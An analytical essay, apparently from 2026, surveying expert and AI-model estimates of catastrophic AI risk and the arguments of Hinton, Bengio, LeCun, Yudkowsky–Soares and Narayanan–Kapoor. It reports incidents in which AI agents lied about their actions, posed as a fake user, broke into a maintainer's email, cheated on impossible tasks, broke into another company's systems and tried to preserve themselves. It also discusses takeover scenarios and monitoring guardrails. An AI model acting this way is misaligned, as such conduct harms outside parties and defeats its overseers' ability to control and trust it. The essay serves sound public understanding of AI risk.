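Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", and let them reply in their own words. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team says the survey suggests that AI researchers are not concerned about this threat.

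This is compatible with the median of 5% in the AI Impacts surveys. A researcher could think extinction has a 5% chance and still name disinformation first, because it is already happening. The open question avoids suggesting extinction to respondents, but their answers don't show whether they give it a 5% chance or none. The sample may also be less reliable. AI Impacts notes that only 4% of the people contacted responded, compared with 15% in its own 2023 survey, and that the London team seems to have excluded a fifth of the completed answers.

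People who worry more about AI do not necessarily think a disaster is more likely. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% of US adults held that view and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Among the members of the public surveyed by LEAP, 42% expect AI's overall effect on the US over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of LEAP's experts. Yet these members of the public gave a much lower probability than the experts did to a deadly or very costly AI event by 2050.

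For the same reason, the survey Sandle reported in November is weak evidence of how likely AI researchers think disaster is. More than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems, but a researcher might want a slowdown because of a 30% risk of extinction, a 1% risk, or the effect on jobs.

### Asking the AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a public dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes. Every week, each model searches the web and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The dashboard shows the median forecast of four models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

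| Probability of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI: AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Caused by AI: LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| From any cause: AI models | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| From any cause: LEAP experts | – | 4.2% | 10% |

The models' estimates for 2050 and 2100 are two to three times the experts'. Some of the gap may reflect news, since the experts answered before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July. But the models also gave about twice the experts' figure for catastrophe from any cause, so their forecasts may be more pessimistic in general, or they may be more likely to assign high probabilities to distant events.

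The institute also asks each model for its forecast if AI advances faster than expected over the next six months. When the models assumed progress at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts, their estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. Estimates also rose with faster progress in LEAP's scenarios, though those scenarios varied AI progress much more.

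The main argument for taking these forecasts seriously is that in July 2026 an AI model equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill. But neither the model's record nor the superforecasters' can show how well anyone can forecast a catastrophe in 2100.

The four models are also less independent than four people would be. Two come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, they learned from much of the same text, and they can read human estimates online, including LEAP's. Agreement between the models and the experts would therefore be only weak evidence that either group is right. The models are also forecasting the behaviour of systems like themselves. If one of them were misaligned in the way the question is meant to capture, its answer would be especially untrustworthy.

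Despite what they have in common, the models don't agree closely. Opus 5 put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1.5%, while GPT-6 Astra put it at 7.5%. AIRO also covers periods as short as six months and smaller harms, such as incidents that together cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage. Some of those forecasts can be checked within a few years.

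## Hinton, Bengio and LeCun: three founders of deep learning who disagree

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on deep learning. Almost all current AI uses this method of training large neural networks. Hinton has put the risk of catastrophe above 50%, Bengio at around 20%, and LeCun thinks it is very small. LeCun did postdoctoral research under Hinton, and all three know the technology and one another's arguments well. Unlike most survey respondents, they have explained their reasons in public.

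### Hinton's own figure and his public one

In 2024, Hinton said of the existential threat, "I actually think the risk is more than 50 percent." *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes the remark. It is a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, the companion to a book that argues for stopping the development of superhuman AI. Hinton seldom uses that figure because other people he respects think the risk is lower. With his better-known estimate of 10–20%, he tries to take everybody's opinion into account.

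Hinton's 10–20% estimate hasn't always referred to the same outcome. In 2025, TechSpot reported it as the chance that AI eventually takes control from humans. In an interview that June, transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton gave the same range for AI wiping people out and said it was "just gut". In September 2026, the BBC asked him about an AI company researcher's warning that the risk of extinction within ten years was greater than 10%. According to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026), he replied that 10% "seems not an unreasonable estimate to me", but that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one.

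| When | Hinton's figure | Outcome | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Above 50% | "Existential threat" | None given |
| 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes control | "Eventually" |
| June 2025 | 10–20% | AI wipes people out | None given |
| September 2026 | About 10% | AI kills everyone | Ten years |

The second row should be at least as high as the third if most AI-caused extinctions would involve a takeover, since a takeover needn't kill anyone. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report of the BBC interview, also describes how Hinton used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now thinks it could come within ten. Someone who expects the danger to come all at once, when superintelligence arrives, could keep the same total probability while moving the date. But Hinton's range has stayed the same while both the outcome and the deadline changed, so it looks more like a general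 level of worry than a forecast.

Hinton's reasoning, a version of instrumental convergence, is clearer than his numbers. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) recounts his example of a system told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that getting rid of people is the best way to do it. A very intelligent one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide to have a better world to live in. Hinton doesn't find this very reassuring, because a system can understand what people want without caring about it. At present, he says, the main concern of AI systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them".

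He also doubts that people can supervise something much cleverer than themselves, which he compares to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult. There are few examples in nature of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. One he likes is a baby, whose mother responds to its cries because she cares about it. He hopes that people could coexist with AI on similar terms (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*), but he thinks current training methods don't achieve this. At a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said that a system whose answers people like may still be pursuing goals that nobody intended, as the journalist Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*.

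Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that Hinton's 10–20% estimate was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton answered that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). This is a good answer to someone who accepts the 10% and wants to carry on regardless, but it doesn't answer Huang, who disputes the figure.

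A better objection to Hinton than Huang's is that people already supervise others who know far more than they do. Hospital boards oversee surgeons, and voters oversee governments full of specialists, through audits, second opinions and the power to dismiss. These methods can work even when the supervisor is less clever, as long as the specialists don't all deceive the supervisor together and can still be dismissed. So Hinton's comparison with a child shows that supervision gets harder as the gap in ability grows, but not that it must fail.

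His latest statements are gloomy but not fatalistic. In early November he said people might have been better off never developing AI, according to TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’*. Later that month, when Kennedy (2026) asked him in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* whether AI could really exterminate humanity, he said there was "a significant chance of that" but thought people could still do a lot to prevent it.

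### Bengio's case against agents

In 2023 Bengio said he had arrived at "around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". He gave no date and didn't define "catastrophic". He had been asking people to convince him there was nothing to worry about, and nobody had.

Two years later, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the precautionary principle should apply because the likelihood of catastrophe is unknown and its severity is extreme. They want AI research to continue, but they want developers to separate intelligence from agency, meaning the ability to act on the world in pursuit of goals, because they think most of the danger comes from combining the two.

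They propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without trying to change it. It has two parts. One generates theories that could account for the available data and judges how probable each is. The other answers questions by consulting all the theories, weighted by their probabilities. For a question about whether an action *a* would cause harm, given data *D*, the calculation is

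$$P(\text{harm}\mid a,D)=\sum_{T}P(\text{harm}\mid a,T)\,P(T\mid D)$$

where the sum runs over the theories *T*.

Such a system could act as a guardrail on an ordinary AI agent. Suppose the agent wants to run a command on a company's servers. The leading theory, with a probability of 99%, says the command is routine and has a 0.001% chance of doing damage. A rival theory, with a probability of 1%, says there is a 50% chance that it will wipe the backups. A guardrail that trusted only the leading theory would let the command through. One that weighs both gets a risk of about 0.5%, and would block the command if the company had set its limit at 0.1%. (The figures are an illustration.)

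A system that only predicts can still affect the world, since an election forecast may change how people vote. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have it answer as if it didn't exist or had no influence on events, so that it gains nothing by making its forecasts come true. They also argue that more computing power would make it safer, because its training has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and a bigger system should get closer to that solution. They contrast this with evidence that current AI becomes more prone to deception as developers train it with more computing power.

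Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reported that by January 2026 this work had made Bengio more optimistic "by a big margin". He was "now very confident" that developers could build AI without hidden goals, but his estimate of the risk also depends on whether anyone uses such a design. *If Anyone Builds It* objects to single p(doom) figures on similar grounds, since a person who thinks the world can't prevent a catastrophe may give the same number as one who thinks it can but won't.

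Bengio has sounded worried about the second possibility since then. In June 2026 he said that leading models had already crossed red lines by lying, carrying out cyberattacks and trying to preserve themselves (*AI Scientist Bengio on Engineering Safer Agents*, 2026). In a July interview (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026), he stressed governance and international cooperation as well as technical work. In October he and Hinton joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. The two have also co-written a proposal for minimum safety budgets.

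Critics of Scientist AI doubt that it would be as sound in practice as in theory. They also think it may come too late, because the leading companies are advancing fast and matching them is so expensive. 80,000 Hours' *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* puts both objections to Bengio. The promise about computing power applies to the best solution of the training problem, which a real system only approximates. A very capable agent might search for harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe.

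It may also be hard to stop people from turning a purely predictive system into an agent. Anyone with a system that predicts the results of actions can ask which action is most likely to make them rich, carry it out, and ask again. This loop behaves much like an agent, even though the system itself has no goals. Companies have strong reasons to build it, since customers will pay for AI that does work as well as AI that answers questions. Bengio's proposal therefore does more to show how a safe system could be built than to address what other developers will build.

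### LeCun's case that people can design the danger out

LeCun doesn't give a precise probability. Axios reported in September 2026 that he says any guess is a wild one but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Hinton says LeCun believes people will always be in control because they will build AI to be obedient.

One of LeCun's reasons is that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. Humans evolved as social animals that compete for status, and machines did not. Another reason is that today's large language models, which learn by predicting text, won't reach human-level intelligence. In Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he says these models use a fixed amount of computation for every response, however hard the question, and can't think at length as people do.

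This second reason supports his optimism less than it seems to. In the same discussion, LeCun said that AI could reach human level within five to ten years through other designs, so his low estimate must depend on people keeping control of those designs rather than on AI staying weak.

LeCun wants to replace language models with what he calls objective-driven AI. Such a system would have a model of the world, learned largely from video and other sensory data. It would use the model to predict the results of different sequences of actions, then choose the sequence that best meets its objective without breaking built-in guardrails. According to Stellar Moments, LeCun accepts that nobody can guarantee how a language model will behave, because its training covers only a tiny share of the prompts it could receive. He blames the design of language models rather than intelligence itself. He expects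 objective-driven systems to become safe as aircraft did, through careful engineering and regulation.

LeCun and Bengio both distrust current language models, and both would build a model of the world. Bengio wants only to ask that model questions, but LeCun wants systems that plan "so as to fulfill an objective", as he put it in a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. The argument about instrumental convergence applies to systems of this kind.

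An incident that Field describes shows why the absence of a drive to dominate may not be enough to make AI safe. During a safety evaluation in 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. The person who maintained the software was keeping the agent from completing its task, so the agent lied about what it had done, created a second identity that posed as an ordinary user to back up its request, and broke into the maintainer's email.

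LeCun could reply that this was a language model, and that a proper guardrail would have ruled such plans out. But someone would have to write that guardrail, which Bengio and colleagues compare to drafting a law without loopholes. People have never managed that when others have a strong interest in finding them. The warehouse system described earlier could obey a rule against disabling its off switch and still persuade the staff never to use the switch. Aircraft are a poor comparison because they don't look for ways around their safety features. Aircraft engineers also learned much of what they know from crashes, but Hinton told the Guardian in October that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance."

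LeCun's record on language models is another reason for doubt. Longterm Wiki's *Yann LeCun* credits him with good long-term instincts about AI design, but finds that he has repeatedly underestimated what language models would soon be able to do. Developers have since trained models to spend much longer on harder problems, which removes one of the two limits he named.

In May 2026, LeCun called fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and wrong, and said they were making some teenagers depressed (Axios, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026). He also told people not to listen to AI chief executives, who "have a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful (Capacity, *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’*, 2026). That warning is fair, but it also applies to LeCun, who is executive chairman of AMI Labs (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026), which he founded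 to build an alternative approach to AI.

### Three ways to combine 50%, 20% and 0.01%

An outsider who can't settle these arguments may want to combine the three views, using 50% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and 0.01% for LeCun. These numbers are only illustrative, since the first two date from 2024 and 2023 and refer to loosely defined outcomes, and the third stands in for LeCun's comparison with nuclear war. Hinton's 50% is a better input than his 10–20%, because the lower figure already allows for the views of people like LeCun, and using it would count LeCun's opinion twice.

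The average is

$$\frac{50\%+20\%+0.01\%}{3}\approx 23\%$$

and the median is 20%. Another common method uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The three probabilities correspond to odds of 1, 0.25 and about 0.0001. Their geometric mean is the cube root of their product:

$$(1\times 0.25\times 0.0001)^{1/3}\approx 0.029$$

Odds of 0.029 correspond to a probability of about 3%. The same three opinions therefore give a risk of 23%, 20% or 3%, depending on the rule.

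| Hinton, Bengio, LeCun | Average | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 20%, 0.01% | 23% | 20% | 3% |
| 50%, 20%, 1% | 24% | 20% | 12% |
| 50%, 20%, 0.0001% | 23% | 20% | 0.6% |
| 90%, 20%, 0.01% | 37% | 20% | 6% |
| 50%, 5%, 0.01% | 18% | 5% | 2% |

As in the earlier example with nine answers, the average suits someone who thinks each of the three is equally likely to be right. Whether LeCun means one in a hundred or one in a million barely affects the average, but a change in Hinton's figure affects it a lot.

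The geometric mean of the odds suits a different case, where all three are interpreting the same evidence and each gets the odds wrong by some factor, too high or too low, so that the errors tend to cancel. The result then depends heavily on whether LeCun means 1% or 0.0001%, although few people can tell such small probabilities apart by feel. Because this method multiplies the odds together, an answer of exactly zero from one expert would make the result zero, whatever the other two believed.

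One advantage of this rule over the average is that it gives the same result whether the outsider combines the three estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose all three men accept evidence that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten. Their estimates become about 91%, 71% and 0.1%, which average 54%. If the outsider instead averages the original estimates and then updates, the result is 75%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 23% in either order, but this consistency doesn't make the starting figure of 3% any more accurate.

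Taking the median of three experts means deferring to the middle one, in this case Bengio, so the result depends heavily on who is on the panel. Adding the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament, who put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, would halve the panel's median to about 10%.

All of these rules give the three scientists equal weight, which is itself a judgement. An outsider who finds LeCun more convincing could give him 80% of the weight and the others 10% each, for a weighted average of 7%. To bring the average below 1%, the outsider would have to give LeCun more than 97% of the weight and split the rest evenly between Hinton and Bengio. Few people who have heard all three could honestly claim to be that sure. But the same arithmetic would give a lot of influence to anyone who named a high number, so the average is only as reliable as the reasons for taking Hinton and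 Bengio seriously.

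## Near-certain catastrophe or normal technology: two opposed schools

The fullest arguments for near-certain disaster and for continued human control come from a book and an essay published in 2025. In the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, it will kill everyone on Earth. In the essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Both pairs expect AI to become much more capable than it is now, but they disagree about the consequences.

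### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction

Their argument starts from the claim that AI won't level off near human ability. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) use the board game Go as an example in *The Problem*, a shorter statement of MIRI's position that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote. Within about a year, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. They think this is typical of what happens when people automate a mental task.

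The next step in the argument is that developers grow AI systems rather than design them. An automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until the system does well on its training tasks, but nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers. Developers can test how the system behaves, but You On AI's *Grown, Not Crafted*, a commentary on the book, points out that such tests cover only the conditions somebody thought to try. More capable systems will encounter untested conditions more often.

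Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce systems that pursue goals, because persistence helps with long and difficult tasks. But they don't expect the goals to be the intended ones. They compare training with natural selection, which favoured people who liked sweet, energy-rich food. People now satisfy that craving with artificial sweeteners that provide no energy. A system trained to be helpful could likewise acquire preferences that it satisfies by being helpful during training, but satisfies in other ways once it has more options.

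Such a system needn't hate people to harm them. UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025) illustrates this with chimpanzees. One chimp can easily beat a man in a fight, but humans have nearly driven the species to extinction without meaning to. Goals that look compatible can still conflict. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but instrumental convergence gives each a reason to take control of the same resources.

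Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how a superintelligence would win such a conflict. Someone who plays a strong chess program can't predict its moves either, but can be fairly sure of losing.

Finally, they think there will be no second try. Developers can only practise on systems too weak to take over, so the first system strong enough to do so will also be the first real test of whether their methods work at that level. A space probe presents a similar problem, since engineers can test it on the ground but can't reach it after launch.

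Bensinger and colleagues call extinction the "expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with roughly today's understanding. They think governments could still prevent this, which is why MIRI wants a ban. Yudkowsky is a little less certain than his reputation suggests. Hinton once put Yudkowsky's confidence at 99.999%, and the If Anyone Builds It site replies that this "would constitute an insane degree of confidence".

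MIRI's certainty is unusual even among people who work on AI risk. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that when he was handing out grants, he asked what MIRI offered that other safety groups didn't and was told "moral clarity". He counts himself among the majority in the field who are uncertain and confused.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet were, meaning that it will be important but will change society only as fast as people and organisations can adapt. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity still hardly showed in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to rebuild their factories around production lines. Self-driving cars are a more recent example, from AI itself. They improved through a loop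 of practice and correction similar to the one AlphaZero used when it played chess against itself and became better than any human within hours. But the cars took more than two decades, because mistakes on a real road are dangerous.

They also object to the word "intelligence". They say control depends on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans are biologically much like their distant ancestors but far more powerful because of their knowledge and tools. They see AI as another such tool, so the relevant comparison is between an AI system and people who have AI systems of their own.

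On this view, AI systems get most of their power from the people who deploy them, and those people hand it over in stages. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods from engineering and computer security to having a person approve every action, since that person would soon approve actions without checking them. Circuit breakers can stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and simpler, more reliable AI systems can monitor more capable ones. Under the principle of "least privilege", a system gets only the access its task requires. The warehouse system described earlier, for example, would be able to change the delivery schedule but not the building's power supply.

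"AI as Normal Technology" treats deception by AI systems as an engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a system they suspect, and better AI also helps them detect deception. If some misaligned systems still get through, hardened infrastructure and good cybersecurity should limit the damage, as they do with human attackers.

Companies also have reasons to be careful. Waymo, the self-driving company with the strongest reputation for safety, became the market leader, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these incentives don't always work, since social media companies faced little pressure because their harms were hard to prove. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission for anyone worried about loss of control.

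Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that the risk of catastrophic misalignment is zero. They call it "speculative", meaning that nobody knows whether it is zero, but research could find out. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path already determined whether it would hit, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is different, because no amount of measurement now would show whether one will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor give no probability for an AI catastrophe because they think such figures have no sound basis.

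### The premise where they part

*AI as Normal Technology* contains a simple diagram of how AI might escape control, in which greater capability leads to greater power and greater power leads to loss of control. To prevent this, people have to break one of the two links.

| Question | Yudkowsky and Soares | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI become far more capable than today? | Yes, and probably soon | Yes, with no fixed limit |
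| Can people keep very capable AI from gaining dangerous power? | No | Yes, with ordinary safeguards |
| Can people rely on alignment to make powerful AI safe? | Not with current methods | Only as one defence among several |
| Will people be able to learn from failures? | From small ones, but the decisive one is final | Yes, because AI spreads gradually |

Neither pair would trust alignment alone to make a very powerful system safe, so their main disagreement is about how capability leads to power. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI mostly has the power people give it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a capable enough system can take power nobody gave it, for example by exploiting software flaws or paying people to help. Slow adoption by most companies is a real protection if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but it makes little difference if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, because a single system could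 do the damage.

The two pairs may also be partly describing different periods. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with much more advanced AI but decline to say what comes after it. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers. A reader could accept their account of the next 15 years and still fear what Yudkowsky and Soares describe after that. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people will be better able to prepare by then. That answer depends on AI abilities not jumping suddenly, and they reject the idea of such a jump.

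Compromise between the schools is hard because each one's remedies would worsen the danger the other fears. Restricting advanced AI to a few closely watched companies might help contain a superintelligence. But it would also concentrate economic power, and a flaw in one company's model could affect everyone who relied on it. Releasing models openly has the opposite effects. Narayanan and Kapoor even think that some safety measures give AI more power than it needs. One example is letting a chatbot read a user's search history to judge whether a request is malicious.

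### Gowers and whether an AI can want anything

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, came to these arguments as an outsider. In the summer of 2026 Jacob Tsimerman received the same medal and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Tsimerman then founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and asked Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he accepted because he didn't know how worried he ought to be.

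Gowers thinks of the debate as a stack of layers. The bottom layer holds the objections people think of first, the next holds the standard replies, and so on. He recognised that his own objections had come from the bottom layer. In January 2025 he had recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never published. He now thinks this was probably because he had so little new to offer. His main argument at the time was that an AI system can't want to kill people unless it has wants.

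He has since given up that objection. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, summarises where Gowers ended up, with the probability of doom as a product of three terms:

$$P(\text{doom})=P(W)\,P(K\mid W)\,P(A\mid K,W)$$

*W* stands for AI having wants of any kind, *K* for a wish to kill people, and *A* for the ability to do so. Gowers puts the probability of *W* at "basically 100%" because he defines wants as outward behaviour that "it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims". Cheung compares this to how people say that a cat scratching at a door wants to come in, without first settling what the cat feels.

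Gowers's definition of wants makes the claim testable, but it doesn't make AI more dangerous. Someone using a stricter definition might give AI a 50% chance of having wants and those wants a 20% chance of being lethal, which makes a 10% chance of lethal wants. Under Gowers's definition, the first number rises to 100%, but the second has to fall to 10% because many harmless systems now count as having wants. Only people who had dismissed the risk solely because AI lacks feelings need to raise their estimates.

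The second term is also too narrow. Humans never set out to wipe out chimpanzees, and the system in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument may just have a goal that would use up what people need to live. The term should cover any goal whose pursuit would kill people, which is more likely than a goal of killing them.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry takes the opposite view, answering the title question of *What Does AI Want?* with "nothing much". That could be true of a system left to itself, but it is little comfort about one that somebody has given a task. According to Cheung, OpenAI had trained the agents in the July 2026 break-in to be very persistent, then set them a test in which 30–40% of the tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents with impossible tasks kept looking for ways to cheat, so their persistence was enough to cause trouble even without ambitions of their own.

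AI can be dangerous without wanting anything, in any sense of the word. A terrorist can use an obedient model, and a badly built one can crash a power grid. A takeover is harder to explain without wants, because something has to make the system keep finding ways around people's attempts to stop it. Gowers's definition covers only this persistence.

Gowers says he is far too uncertain to argue for a particular position. He found *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* better than its reviews had led him to expect. He thinks even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is very valuable. If mathematicians could lower the probability by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

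### Weak points in the case for near-certainty

Even reviewers who take AI risk seriously have found gaps in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In *More Was Possible*, Collier calls it less coherent than their earlier writing and says it relies on premises they don't fully explain. A reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, welcomes close argument over details but finds her review disappointing. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) objects on a more basic level that a near-certain conclusion needs nearly certain premises.

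If four premises each have a 90% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the conclusion has a 66% chance. For the conclusion to reach 95%, each premise would need a chance of about 98.7%. Soares would reply, as he did to Carlsmith, that survival also takes several steps and that breaking an argument into pieces can mislead. Even so, a reader who finds every step likely but not nearly certain should be very worried about catastrophe but far from certain of it.

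The evolution analogy doesn't give enough support to the step from wrong goals to lethal goals. Unlike natural selection, developers look for unwanted goals and can train against the ones they find, so animal breeding is a closer comparison in that respect. Dogs mostly like what people bred them to like. But the comparison fails once a system, unlike a dog, understands the selection process and behaves well to get through it. This possibility makes bad goals harder to rule out, but doesn't show that they are nearly inevitable.

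The red-and-cubes example relies on instrumental convergence, which is much weaker for systems that finish a task and stop. Companies may well build systems that keep pursuing a goal instead, but that is a prediction about companies and needs its own evidence.

The "no second try" argument depends on a sharp break between systems that can't take over and systems that can. If abilities grow gradually, smaller failures should come first and serve as warnings, as Carlsmith expected. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a strong system knows when it can win, so lessons from weaker ones may not carry over. That is possible, but to be nearly certain of catastrophe, they have to be almost sure that those lessons won't carry over.

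### Weak points in the case for normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's historical comparison has a weakness, because AI replaces mental work. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that when machines took over physical work, people moved to mental work. It is unclear where they would move when machines take over mental work too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI, but control is also mental work, and it becomes harder as the systems become more capable.

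They answer that people working with AI will match AI alone. They concede that chess is an exception, because a person working with a chess program can do little better than accept its moves, but they expect few other tasks to be like that. The more such tasks there are, the less people contribute to the team, and the more its safety depends on the AI being trustworthy. A misaligned AI on the team would not help against other misaligned systems.

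The paperclip robot example shows that tests catch systems too stupid to understand an instruction. They may miss the kind Hinton worries about, a system that understands what people want but doesn't share their goals, because it would fetch the paperclips legally as long as someone was checking.

Slow average adoption is also a weaker protection than it seems. Hospitals and factories may take decades to reorganise around AI, but a takeover might need only one careless user with a powerful model and an internet connection. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a system that escapes from an obscure user and copies itself. They rely on stronger infrastructure and cybersecurity to stop it, so their argument depends on how good those defences are and only partly on slow adoption.

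oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the essay owes its popularity mainly to people's hope that it is true. Perhaps so, though an argument can be both comforting and correct.

### How the normal technology view has changed

That September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated the same core view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argued that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so people have many points at which they can intervene. They thought this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because better technical design can't remove the many limits on its power that lie outside the system.

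In a paper described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and others proposed measuring an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. An agent that is right 95% of the time may still be too unpredictable to trust with a bank account. If reliability keeps lagging behind accuracy, companies have good reason to be cautious about deploying agents.

The bigger change came in November 2026, when Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They placed themselves on a chart with two axes. One is how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the other is how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. They put many AI chief executives in one corner, for taking only the potential seriously. Some of the industry's fiercest critics are in the same corner,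 because they also see slowing AI's capabilities as the main way to stay safe. People who want to protect existing institutions from any disruption are in the opposite corner. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously.

| | April 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that automates AI research | Possible, but gradual automation more likely | Worth taking seriously and testing for early warnings |
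| Existing institutions | Several layers of protection against misaligned AI | A source of stability that needs serious reform |
| What people must do | Keep control, with no drastic policies | Make "dramatic institutional change" and build resilience |

The last row slightly exaggerates the shift, since the 2025 statement was about keeping control of AI and the 2026 one is about adapting to it in general. Resilience was already central in 2025, and Kapoor and colleagues still expect the pace of change to depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. But they are now preparing for much faster progress than the original essay emphasised. They are therefore closer to Yudkowsky and Soares on capability, but disagree with them about power as much as before.

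### What 2026 has shown, and what would separate the schools

Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to leave humans far behind in relatively few real mental tasks. Progress in mathematics counts against that prediction, because AI has since solved hundreds of open problems. Tsimerman gave up research partly because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. Kapoor and colleagues can reply that a proof is easy to check, and that they see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected every paper. AI's visible effects on output and employment have also been small so far, as Narayanan and Kapoor's view predicted.

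The July break-in counts against them more directly. It happened during an evaluation, before anyone had deployed the agents to customers, so their claim that risks arise "primarily" from deployment looks weaker. They had also written that agents trained to pursue a single objective over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world, but these agents were effective enough to break into another company. In their favor, people did regain control, and the failures were familiar ones, such as poor isolation, that ordinary security can address.

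Both schools can explain an incident like this, so it should change a neutral reader's view only modestly. Suppose, for illustration, that such an incident by now was 90% likely on Yudkowsky and Soares's view and 50% likely on Narayanan and Kapoor's. Someone who had thought Yudkowsky and Soares 20% likely to be right would raise that estimate to about 31%. Several such incidents would raise it further, especially if each was harder to contain than the last.

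| What to watch | What would favour Yudkowsky and Soares | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting world events | AI clearly beats teams of trained people | AI equals superforecasters on one leading test |
| Persuasion | AI gets people to act against their own interests better than skilled humans can | Few realistic tests |
| Open-ended AI research | Agents do it well without human help | Reviewers rejected their first papers |
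| Unauthorised access | Agents gain it repeatedly, and people find it harder to take back | A serious case in July, without lasting loss of control |

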